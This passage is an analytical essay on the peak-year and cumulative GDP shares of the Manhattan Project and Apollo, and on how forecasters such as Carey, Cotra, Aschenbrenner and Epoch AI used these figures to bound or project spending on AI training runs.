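# Manhattan Project and Apollo spending as a share of GDP, and its use to bound AI investment

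## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost as a share of GDP

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. NASA's Apollo program put astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. In its most expensive year, each took roughly 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. People who forecast spending on artificial intelligence (AI) care about that figure because there are few good precedents for how much of its output a country will put into one technical project. Ryan Carey in 2018 and Ajeya Cotra in 2020 used figures of this kind to set an upper limit on what anyone would pay to train one AI model, and later writers have used them to argue that much larger sums are possible.

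The figures cited for the two programs range from 0.4% to 2% of GDP. Most of that spread comes from writers dividing different sums by different years' GDP.

### Peak-year and cumulative shares

A program's peak-year share is its spending in its most expensive year divided by that year's GDP. It measures the program's demand on the economy at its height. The cumulative share is the program's total cost over all its years divided by a single year's GDP, so it rises with the length of the program and depends on which year's GDP the writer chooses.

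The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. That total is 1.0% of GDP in 1944, which was about $220 billion. GDP grew quickly during the war, so the same total is 2.2% of GDP in 1940, which was about $100 billion. The share is much smaller when measured by annual spending, which peaked at 0.4% of GDP and averaged about 0.2% over the five years.

Both cumulative versions appear in *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015), an essay in favor of far larger nuclear research budgets, with a note that the cost was spread over several years. The essay proposes spending about 1% of GDP every year for a decade. That annual rate is two and a half times the wartime peak, but a reader who remembers that the Manhattan Project cost "1% of GDP" will mistake the proposal for a repeat of the wartime effort.

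### The Manhattan Project

The clearest source for the 0.4% is Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress. Stine takes the project's yearly spending from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, and puts spending in the peak year at 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays (the cash the government paid out that year). A note under the report's table gives the peak year as 1946.

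Manhattan Project spending can't have reached 0.4% of GDP in 1946, because that would have required $0.9 billion. Hewlett and Anderson's accounts, which Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces, add up to $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. That leaves only about $0.3 billion of the roughly $2.2 billion total for 1946, or 0.14% of GDP. Using fiscal years, which then ran from July to June, doesn't resolve the discrepancy. The Brookings figure for spending through August 1945 is roughly $1.75 billion in the dollars of the time, which leaves $0.45 billion for all later spending. To bring fiscal 1946 to $0.9 billion, July and August 1945 would have to supply another $0.45 billion, or about $225 million a month, more than twice the $100 million a month that Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives for mid-1944.

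Stine's two percentages are also evidence against 1946, independent of the project's accounts. If one sum was both 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays, then outlays were about 40% of GDP, or between 33% and 47% allowing for rounding. Federal spending reached that level only during the war. The U.S. government's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2003, Historical Tables* lists public capital investment in fiscal 1943 as 70.7% of outlays and 30.8% of GDP, which puts outlays at 44% of GDP. Defense spending alone was more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). Outlays were still around 42% of GDP in fiscal 1945, but fell to about a quarter in fiscal 1946.

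Both 1944 and 1945 fit the percentages, but 1946 does not. The direct evidence favors 1944, which Brookings names as the year of highest spending. The breakdown of costs also supports 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, divides the cost through the end of 1945 into 73% for plant and 27% for operations. About 80% of all the money went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and 4% went to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb. Spending on a project that is mostly construction peaks while the factories are being built, which was well before the summer of 1945.

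The 0.4% figure is therefore right, but its date should be 1944. It implies spending of about $0.9 billion that year, which leaves about $1.0 billion for 1942, 1943 and 1945 together, and $0.3 billion for 1946. These are rounded inferences. A finer breakdown is hard to find, and Brookings notes that costs per facility per year are apparently unknown. The costs omitted from the accounts are too small to matter. The largest exclusion Brookings lists, the Army Air Forces' work on modifying bombers and training crews, would add less than 0.5% to the total.

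A higher figure of 0.9% also circulates. The investor Tunguz, in a ranking of AI infrastructure against older American projects, gives it as the Manhattan Project's "peak single-year" share, for 1945, with spending of $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so the $36 billion corresponds to $2.0 billion at the time, which is the cost of the whole project. The 0.9% is therefore correct as a cumulative share, not a single-year one, and reading it as a yearly rate overstates the wartime effort by a factor of two.

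I think the 0.4% is weaker evidence of a country's willingness to spend than it seems, if willingness means a considered national choice.

Stine records an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was fifteen times that. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. The final cost shows how much the executive branch could spend in secret during wartime, in a year when the government was already spending more than 40% of GDP.

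A share of GDP can also understate the strain on particular resources. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* cites an estimate that in 1943 the project was using more than half of all Army construction labor and steel.

### Apollo

Congress knew much more about Apollo's cost. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, NASA's staff first projected $10 billion and then $13 billion, and the agency's head, James Webb, told Congress to expect more than $20 billion. Stine, using NASA's figures, puts the total at $19.4 billion over fiscal years 1960 to 1973. Legislators voted for this spending openly, in peacetime and with a realistic estimate, so it is better evidence of what a country will agree to pay.

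Apollo's funding peaked at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966. GDP was then between about $755 billion and $815 billion, depending on the choice of fiscal or calendar year and the revision of the national accounts. Apollo's share was therefore 0.37% to 0.40%, which matches Stine's 0.4%.

NASA's spending covered much besides Apollo, and published figures for its total share of GDP differ. Stine gives NASA's total funding in 1966 as $4.5 billion, which is 0.55% to 0.6% of GDP. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put NASA's share at the peak of Apollo at around 0.8% but do not explain how they arrived at that figure.

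A different GDP series can't close that gap, because $4.5 billion would be 0.8% of GDP only if GDP were about $560 billion, roughly its level in 1961. The spending figure has to be larger. Stine's $4.5 billion appears to cover research and development without construction and staff. NASA's full appropriation for fiscal 1966, the amount Congress granted it, was about $5.2 billion, which raises the share to between 0.63% and 0.69%. NASA's outlays, the amount it paid out that year, were higher still, at about $5.9 billion, because bills from earlier contracts were falling due. That is just under 0.8% of fiscal-year GDP.

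Outlays are therefore very probably the source of the 0.8%. They also account for the 0.7% that Tunguz lists for Apollo in 1966. His $59 billion in 2025 dollars is about $5.9 billion in 1966 dollars, and using calendar-year GDP lowers the share to 0.7%. Both percentages are fair for NASA as a whole but not for Apollo alone, since the agency was also flying weather satellites and planetary probes.

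Apollo's own 0.4% is a little low because it leaves out much of the overhead. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* gives $20.6 billion for the program itself and $25.8 billion with ground facilities, salaries and overhead. If these extra costs also added a quarter in 1966, the peak-year share would be just under 0.5%.

Historians have never agreed on Apollo's total cost. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, describes notes in NASA's archive from a meeting meant to produce a consensus; the note-taker called the data "extremely sketchy." NASA's official figure is $25.4 billion, but Dreier (2020), in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo*, objects that this single sum doesn't show how or when NASA spent the money. Stine suspects that analysts disagree about which activities belong to Apollo, such as the Skylab space station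 and the joint flight with the Soviet Union. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* relies mainly on obligations, the amounts for which NASA signed contracts, as listed in its budget submissions. On that basis, Dreier counts $28.0 billion for the whole lunar effort, including $1.3 billion for Project Gemini, the preparatory two-person flights.

The yearly average is roughly 0.2% of GDP with either total, which is half the peak or less. Spread over 14 fiscal years, $19.4 billion is $1.4 billion a year, or 0.16% of GDP, and $28.0 billion gives 0.23%. The choice of total changes the cumulative share by one percentage point, from 2.4% of 1966 GDP for $19.4 billion to 3.4% for $28.0 billion.

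The Manhattan Project and Apollo took about the same share of GDP at their peaks, but Apollo's cumulative share was more than twice as large because it lasted nearly three times as long. Apollo also took a larger share of federal outlays at its peak, 2.2% compared with 1.0% for the Manhattan Project, because the peacetime budget was a much smaller part of the economy.

### One customer and one goal

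Stine wrote the CRS report because some policymakers wanted a program on this scale for energy, and treated the analogy cautiously. The government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to be sold. Each program also had a single clear goal and responded to a threat that the country's leaders took seriously, a German bomb for the Manhattan Project and Soviet dominance of space for Apollo. Federal energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results needed private buyers. Spending on it peaked at 0.1% of GDP, although its total inflation-adjusted cost over 35 years exceeded Apollo's.

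Stine concluded that these differences may limit how useful the two programs are as a guide to energy policy. The same caution applies to any technology that has to earn back its investment. The 0.4% is what one government spent on something it wanted for itself, while private investors weigh expected revenue, which played no part in the decision to fund either program.

### The published figures compared

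| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 0.4% (Stine; Berg and Ho) | Spending in the peak year, about $0.9 billion | GDP of the same year | Yes, for 1944; Stine's date of 1946 is wrong |
| Manhattan Project, 0.9% (Tunguz) | Whole cost, about $2.0 billion | GDP of 1945 | Only as a cumulative share |
| Manhattan Project, 1% and 2% (*A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research*) | Whole cost, about $2 billion | GDP of 1944 and of 1940 | Yes, as cumulative shares |
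| Apollo, 0.4% (Stine) | Apollo funding in fiscal 1966, $3.0 billion | GDP of 1966 | Yes; nearer 0.5% with overhead |
| Apollo, 0.7% (Tunguz) | Apparently all NASA outlays, $5.9 billion | GDP of calendar 1966 | For NASA, not for Apollo |
| NASA, 0.8% (Berg and Ho) | Probably all NASA outlays, $5.9 billion | GDP of fiscal 1966 | Yes, for NASA as a whole |

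## From 2018 to 2022: a ceiling of 1% of GDP on one training run

In 2018 the AI company OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Over six years of this growth, it rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend, and used the Manhattan Project and Apollo as guides to the most that a rich government would pay.

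Doubling every 3.5 months means growing tenfold in a little under a year. The price of computation was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from larger budgets. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He roughly guessed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The final run would have cost $35 million at public cloud prices, and he assumed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, then allowed for preliminary runs. He assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment.

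That limit is 20,000 times the starting cost, or 4.3 tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase took 1.1 to 1.4 years, so the trend would reach the limit in five to six years, in 2023 or 2024. Companies would have to stop sooner, because Amazon and Google each had a research budget of around $20 billion, which the cost of an experiment would reach in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialized hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. Carey's overall range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years. He called his figures upper bounds because the trend could also end early for other reasons, such as disappointing returns.

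In a footnote, Carey makes a small calculation error by treating 0.97 *years per tenfold increase* as 0.97 *tenfold increases per year*. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach $200 billion in 4.5 to 5.5 years. The argument still holds, because costs grow so fast that the end date depends little on most of the inputs, including the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.4% brings the date forward by only about half a year.

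### The source of Carey's 1%

Carey states in a footnote that "Peak spending for the Manhattan project itself was around 1%." His source is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 Belfer Center study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan that drew lessons for AI policy from nuclear weapons and three other military technologies. The sentence he quotes compares the project's "three-year cost of $2 billion" with the GDP of 1945. This gives a reasonable figure for the project's cumulative cost as a share of GDP, but Carey read it as the peak-year share, which was 0.4%.

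His figure for NASA, about 0.5%, is a single-year share, calculated by dividing the 1966 budget of $4.5 billion by GDP of $815 billion. He therefore compared a three-year total with a one-year budget and based his ceiling on the larger number. Peak-year shares for both programs would have supported a ceiling of around 0.5% of GDP, or $100 billion.

### Cotra's spending forecast

Two years later Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included a 1% ceiling in a much larger model. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the numbers were still changing, but forecasters used them for years.

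Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model," which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains as a single AI model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra began with a probability distribution for the computation needed to train such a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and lowered the requirement over time to reflect expected improvements in algorithms. She then estimated how much computation a developer could buy each year by multiplying the FLOP available per dollar by the developer's willingness to spend, meaning the most it would pay for the computation of one training run. The model's probability for a given year is the chance that this amount meets the requirement.

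Cotra started the spending forecast at $1 billion for the largest run in 2025. The most expensive published run in 2020 had cost about $1 million, and she guessed that unreleased ones had cost $2 million to $8 million. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 therefore meant doubling the budget roughly every six months.

For 2040, Cotra looked at what companies could raise. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes her reasoning. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. A large technology company was worth around ten times its cash, and Cotra thought it might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project this promising, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions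 on a project by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years implies a doubling time of "about two years."

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, used the Manhattan Project to check whether $100 billion was believable. He put spending at the project's peak at about 0.5% of GDP, equivalent to $100 billion today. The correct figure of 0.4% gives $84 billion, which is close enough for his purpose, although he was comparing one year of a national program with a single training run.

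Cotra expected spending to level off in the long run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy and then grow with that economy at 3% a year. She justified this by citing the costs of the Manhattan Project, "about ~1.7% of a year of GDP over five years," and Apollo, "about ~3.6% of a year of GDP over its four peak years."

*Transformative AI and Compute* (Lennart Heim, 2021) describes an intermediate step in Cotra's reasoning. She took the historical rate to be around 0.5% of GDP a year for four years, and raised it to 1% a year for up to five years because AI would be worth more than either program. Five years at 1% comes to 5% of one year's GDP. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, so the final run could cost 1% of GDP.

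Cotra's 1% is therefore more permissive than Carey's. Carey imagined the government spending one year's budget on one experiment, whereas Cotra's ceiling allows a project with a cumulative share of 5% of GDP, about five times the Manhattan Project's and well above Apollo's 2.4% to 3.4%.

### Testing the 1.7% and the 3.6%

Cotra's figure of 1.7% probably comes from dividing the Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion cost by 1941 US GDP, which was $129 billion. But the spending began in 1942, and by 1944 nominal GDP was 70% higher than in 1941. Dividing each year's spending by that year's GDP and adding the results gives about 1.0% over the five years, so Cotra's figure is nearly double the actual burden.

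The 3.6% figure for Apollo can't be right for four years of spending. Apollo peaked at 0.4% of GDP, so its four most expensive years took at most 1.6% of a year's GDP. Even NASA as a whole, which peaked at just under 0.8%, could not have taken more than 3.2% over four years. Most likely, 3.6% is the cost of the entire program, which NASA spent over more than a decade, mislabeled as the cost of four peak years. With overhead, Apollo cost $25.8 billion, which is 3.6% of $717 billion, roughly the level of GDP at the start of 1965.

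Cotra chose the 1% ceiling by judgement after looking at the history, so correcting both numbers doesn't automatically lower it, but does put it further above past spending. The ceiling is twice the uncorrected figure of 0.5% a year. The Manhattan Project averaged 0.2% over its five years and Apollo never got much above 0.4%, so 1% is between 2.5 and 5 times the corrected figures.

### What a 0.4% ceiling would change

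Suppose that Cotra had made no upward adjustment and had used the correct peak-year share, 0.4%, for the ceiling on one run. Her spending path is simple enough to work out by hand. Willingness to spend in year *t* is the smaller of two amounts:

- $1 billion × 2^((*t* − 2025)/2), the growth path
- *c* × $21 trillion × 1.03^(*t* − 2020), the ceiling, where *c* is 1% or 0.4% and $21 trillion is US GDP in 2020

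The 1% ceiling binds in about 2042, when the largest run costs $406 billion. The 0.4% ceiling binds in about 2039, at $149 billion.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1% of GDP | Ceiling of 0.4% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $32 billion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $181 billion | $152 billion |
| 2045 | $1,024 billion | $440 billion | $176 billion |
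| 2050 | $5,793 billion | $510 billion | $204 billion |

The historical share makes no difference before 2039. After 2042, the lower ceiling cuts the budget by a factor of 2.5, which delays the model's dates by less than two years. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years. Together with GDP growth, these trends would offset the smaller budget in about 1.4 to 1.8 years, as long as both kinds of progress continued at that pace.

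Other parts of the model are far more uncertain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the computation required spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she devoted relatively little time to willingness to spend.

Other choices in the spending forecast matter as much as the history. A hundredfold rise in 15 years is a doubling every 2.26 years. Cotra rounds this to two years, which is why the table shows $181 billion in 2040 instead of her $100 billion. Without the rounding, spending reaches the 1% ceiling in about 2045. Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, which would delay this to 2047. If the largest run in 2025 cost $300 million, Cotra's conservative figure, and spending then doubled every two years, it would reach the ceiling in 2046.

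### National or world output

A commenter on the draft questioned the use of national GDP, because the spenders might well be multinational companies whose fortunes depend on the world economy. World output is about four times that of the United States. In the worked example, spending reaches a ceiling four times as high in about 2047, more than four years after it reaches Cotra's. That is a bigger change than the historical error makes, and in the opposite direction.

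Cotra replied that she had considered world output, but that whenever she used it she wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination across the world would probably remain weaker than within something the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it had more reference points. This is a reasonable defense of that choice, but the reference points were presumably the megaprojects, and both of her figures for those were too high.

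She also suggested that it would be better to model the firm directly. This meant estimating the economic surplus a transformative model would create, the share its developer would capture and the size of the largest firms, then working out how much a rational firm should invest. The commenter thought actual spending could exceed this amount, since wealthy owners sometimes pay for exploration or philanthropy without expecting a return. Cotra expected spending to fall short of it, because a firm might be unable to raise that much capital.

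A model of the firm would not need a historical analogy. Cotra's estimate for 2040 is a step toward such a model because it rests on cash and borrowing power, which makes it easier to defend than the 1% ceiling.

### Outlay and willingness to pay

A more basic problem with taking a ceiling from past spending is that the government might have been willing to pay more. The Manhattan Project's fifteenfold cost overrun and almost unlimited funding from Congress suggest that 0.4% of GDP was not the most the United States would have paid. If the uranium plants had cost twice as much, the War Department would very likely have built them anyway.

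Carey's footnote gives some evidence for this view, quoting Allen and Chan's finding that nuclear weapons averaged 30% of defense spending from 1947 to 1952, and that defense was 15% of GDP in 1952. Carey multiplied the two to get 4.5% of GDP "for several years." That overstates the spending, because the Korean War had sharply raised the defense share by 1952. In the late 1940s defense was about 5% of GDP, which would put nuclear weapons nearer 1.5%. Even 1.5% is almost four times the wartime peak, and the government was spending it in peacetime on more of the same technology.

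Actual spending is thus a lower bound on willingness to pay, whereas Carey and Cotra both needed an upper bound. Cotra's increase from 0.5% to 1% can be seen as an allowance for the difference, but neither program's history shows how large that allowance should be.

### The forecasts of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster expected $35 million by 2024, and the forecasts for later years implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050 and less than $20 billion in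 2100, far below any ceiling under discussion.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model. The probability that the computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090. The doubling time of spending was the largest cause of these changes. The superforecasters did not endorse the model, and their own probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs.

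Many of them had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One team used Carey's projection as a reason to expect lower spending. It noted that on his trend the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It also noted that the trend would soon reach $200 billion, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets.

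The team was right that the trend had broken, but this was no reason to expect spending to stay flat, because it could still grow more than 40,000-fold before reaching Carey's ceiling. Other participants allowed for much larger sums, citing competition between the United States and China or a public project modeled on the Manhattan Project. By July 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date had already passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, though it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025.

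In August 2022, while the tournament was under way, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and gave a 35% probability that it would arrive by 2036 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a greater chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and faster progress than she had expected. She moved the date earlier even though she had become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. On her original spending path, spending would not reach the 1% ceiling until 2042, two years after her new median.

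## 2024 and 2025: the same figures as a case for larger investment

Carey and Cotra used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate a limit on AI spending, but in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same figures to argue that spending could go much higher. He had worked at OpenAI until that April, and launched his essays alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecast that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. Each program peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $100 billion a year today, an amount he called "surprisingly small." A trillion dollars is about 3% of US GDP, so he needed larger precedents to support his forecast.

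Aschenbrenner's argument needs only a lower bound on what people will pay, which past spending can supply. But a precedent doesn't show that investors will spend as much on AI, so he relied on revenue to argue that they would. OpenAI's sales had doubled in six months, to $2 billion a year in February 2024. If that trend continued, he estimated, a large technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. He expected such companies to then invest hundreds of billions each.

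### The two projections

Aschenbrenner made separate projections for the largest training cluster (the linked chips, buildings and power supply on which a company trains a model) and for all AI investment. In the table for clusters, he counted chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost of the largest cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
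| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt, a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts, over 20% of US electricity |

Aschenbrenner started from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which had about 25,000 older chips, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, that many H100s would cost $250 million, about half the cost of a cluster. He assumed that training computation would keep growing tenfold every two years and that each H100 equivalent would need one kilowatt of power.

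Ten thousand times $500 million is $5 trillion. He reduced this to about $1 trillion by assuming that computation per dollar would improve by 35% a year. Six years of that improvement, starting in 2024, would bring the figure down to $830 billion, and eight years, starting in 2022, would bring it down to $450 billion. He described the numbers as rough, and a factor of two matters little when each row is ten times the last.

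These are the costs of building a cluster, while Cotra's estimates of willingness to spend covered only the computation for one training run. If a cluster lasts three years, a 100-day run uses about 9% of its life, so a run on the trillion-dollar cluster would cost about $90 billion. That is 0.3% of US GDP in 2024, well below Cotra's 1% ceiling. It is also close to the $100 billion that she thought a developer might pay in 2040, though Aschenbrenner's forecast reaches that level ten years earlier.

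His projection for all AI investment is much larger. The table adds shares of GDP, calculated here using 2024 GDP of about $29 trillion for the United States and $110 trillion for the world.

| Year | Total AI investment | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | Power as a share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1–2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 1.7% | 0.5% | 5% |
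| 2028 | $2 trillion | 6.9% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 28% | 7% | 100% |

Nvidia's data center sales were approaching $100 billion a year, and close to half of data center spending went on things other than chips. From this and the large technology companies' rising budgets, Aschenbrenner estimated AI investment of $100 billion to $200 billion in 2024. He then doubled the total every year, with some rounding. He projected that the largest cluster would grow faster than the total because he expected the industry to consolidate into a few leading companies.

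He gets 3% by dividing worldwide investment by US GDP alone, which is reasonable if American companies pay for most of it. If the spending is spread around the world, it should be compared with world GDP, and $1 trillion is 0.9% of that.

In 2025, The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compared the 0.4% of GDP with Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years, and concluded that ten times as much was probably possible. The essay mixes up two of Aschenbrenner's projections. It gives $1 trillion a year as what he thought AGI would need, and pairs it with 20% of US electricity, which was his figure for a trillion-dollar cluster. He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI.

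### Railways and telecoms as yearly shares

The largest private precedent Aschenbrenner cites is the British railway boom. He put railway investment from 1841 to 1850 at about 40% of British GDP, which would be $11 trillion in the United States today. The 40% is a total for the decade, so it can't be compared directly with the annual figure of 0.4%.

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) lists railway investment and GDP for each year. Investment over the decade totalled £180 million, or 34% of the average annual GDP of £533 million. Dividing by the GDP of 1842 or 1843, when the economy was smaller, gives 39%, so the choice of year may explain the 40% figure. Investment averaged 3.4% of GDP a year, but it was about 1% in 1844 and 7.3% in 1847, when half of all British investment went into railways.

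In other work, Odlyzko gives 15% to 20% of GDP for the railway manias of the 1840s and 1860s. That fits the 18% total for 1846 to 1848, the three heaviest years of the 1840s. This lower estimate therefore seems to leave out the quieter years before and after the boom.

Aschenbrenner puts telecom investment between 1996 and 2001 at nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars. USTelecom, an industry association, gives an average of $85.6 billion a year for that period in its *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025), a total of $514 billion. The Phoenix Center, a policy research group, used government data to reach $572 billion, according to *Telecom Act Spurred Investment*. If both totals are in the dollars of the time, they equal $970 billion to $1.1 trillion today, which supports Aschenbrenner's figure. US GDP averaged about $9.4 trillion over those years, so telecom investment was 0.9% to 1.0% of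 GDP a year. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, puts the peak at 1.2%, in 2000.

| Precedent | Average yearly share of GDP | Peak-year share |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, fiscal 1960–1973 | About 0.2% | 0.4% |
| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | 0.9–1.0% | 1.2% |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | 3.4% | 7.3% |

As a share of US GDP, Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion a year is therefore about equal to the railway average and almost three times the telecom peak. His $2 trillion for 2028 is close to the railway peak, and his $8 trillion for 2030 has no private precedent. The $8 trillion would match Britain's peak year of railway investment as a share of world GDP, but the whole world would have to invest at that rate.

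Railways and telecoms are better guides to AI companies than the two government programs, because private investors paid for them and expected a profit, though many did not make one. By the end of 1849 Charlotte Brontë's railway shares had fallen from a high of £120 to £20, and Odlyzko quotes *The Economist* in 1855 calling the railways "great failures" commercially. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and describe the market forecasts of the period as highly inaccurate. Investors can evidently put several percent of GDP into a technology without earning it back. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim about how much could be invested, but not his claim that returns would justify it.

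### War debts and Chinese investment

Aschenbrenner's largest figures are for wartime borrowing. Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than 100% of GDP in the First World War, and the United States borrowed more than 60% in the Second, equivalent to $17 trillion today.

Wartime borrowing is a weaker comparison than the railways. The percentages are again cumulative, and 60% over about four years of war is about 15% a year. The money also paid for entire wars, including soldiers' wages, ships and ammunition. Even a government borrowing on this scale never gave the Manhattan Project more than 0.4% of GDP in a year. A state at war can also tax, ration and conscript, which a company raising money for data centers cannot.

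Supporters of the railway boom made a very similar argument. Britain had spent £107 million, more than a third of its GDP, fighting Napoleon in 1814, and had borrowed a third of the money. Odlyzko reports that the supporters frequently asked why a richer country couldn't spend as much on a productive transport network. They were right that the country could afford it, but investors couldn't infer from this that enough passengers would come.

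Aschenbrenner also cites China, which has invested more than 40% of its GDP a year for two decades. That figure covers all the country's investment, including housing, roads and factories. The comparable US figure is total investment, which is about a fifth of GDP, and AI is only one part of it.

### A Manhattan Project without a budget

In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and Congress to "appropriate trillions for chips and power." He doesn't express the project's spending as a share of GDP or use the 0.4% figure.

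Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project mainly as a precedent for timing. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first, and a full effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be similarly slow to recognize AGI, then to move suddenly. He rejects other parts of the model. Congress didn't know about the bomb project, and he says this probably shouldn't happen again.

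The sums he has in mind are also much larger. Even $2 trillion, the smallest amount that "trillions" could mean, would be 2.3% of GDP a year if Congress spread it over three years, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak. As a precedent, he cites the Covid pandemic, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Much of that money went directly to households and businesses, which takes far less time than building power plants.

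In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, brought the idea to Congress. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the recommendation doesn't specify an amount. The commission asked for authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts government orders ahead of others. The Manhattan Project had a comparable priority rating, so the comparison holds for how the government would obtain materials.

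Forecasters have been less confident than Aschenbrenner that such a project will happen. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. On average, they gave a 34% chance, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%, that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone builds it in the United States by 2035. Funding was an argument both against and for a government-led project, because Congress might refuse to match the companies' budgets but might outspend them after a national security shock. One participant pointed out that a consortium of companies might need only coordination from the government.

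### Epoch AI's calculation

In July 2025 Berg and Ho supplied the missing budget. They defined an AI Manhattan Project as a government initiative that pools private computing resources and spends a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% came to $122 billion a year, and the 0.8% that went to all of NASA came to $244 billion. They used the larger sum for three years to calculate the biggest training run the project could carry out by the end of 2027:

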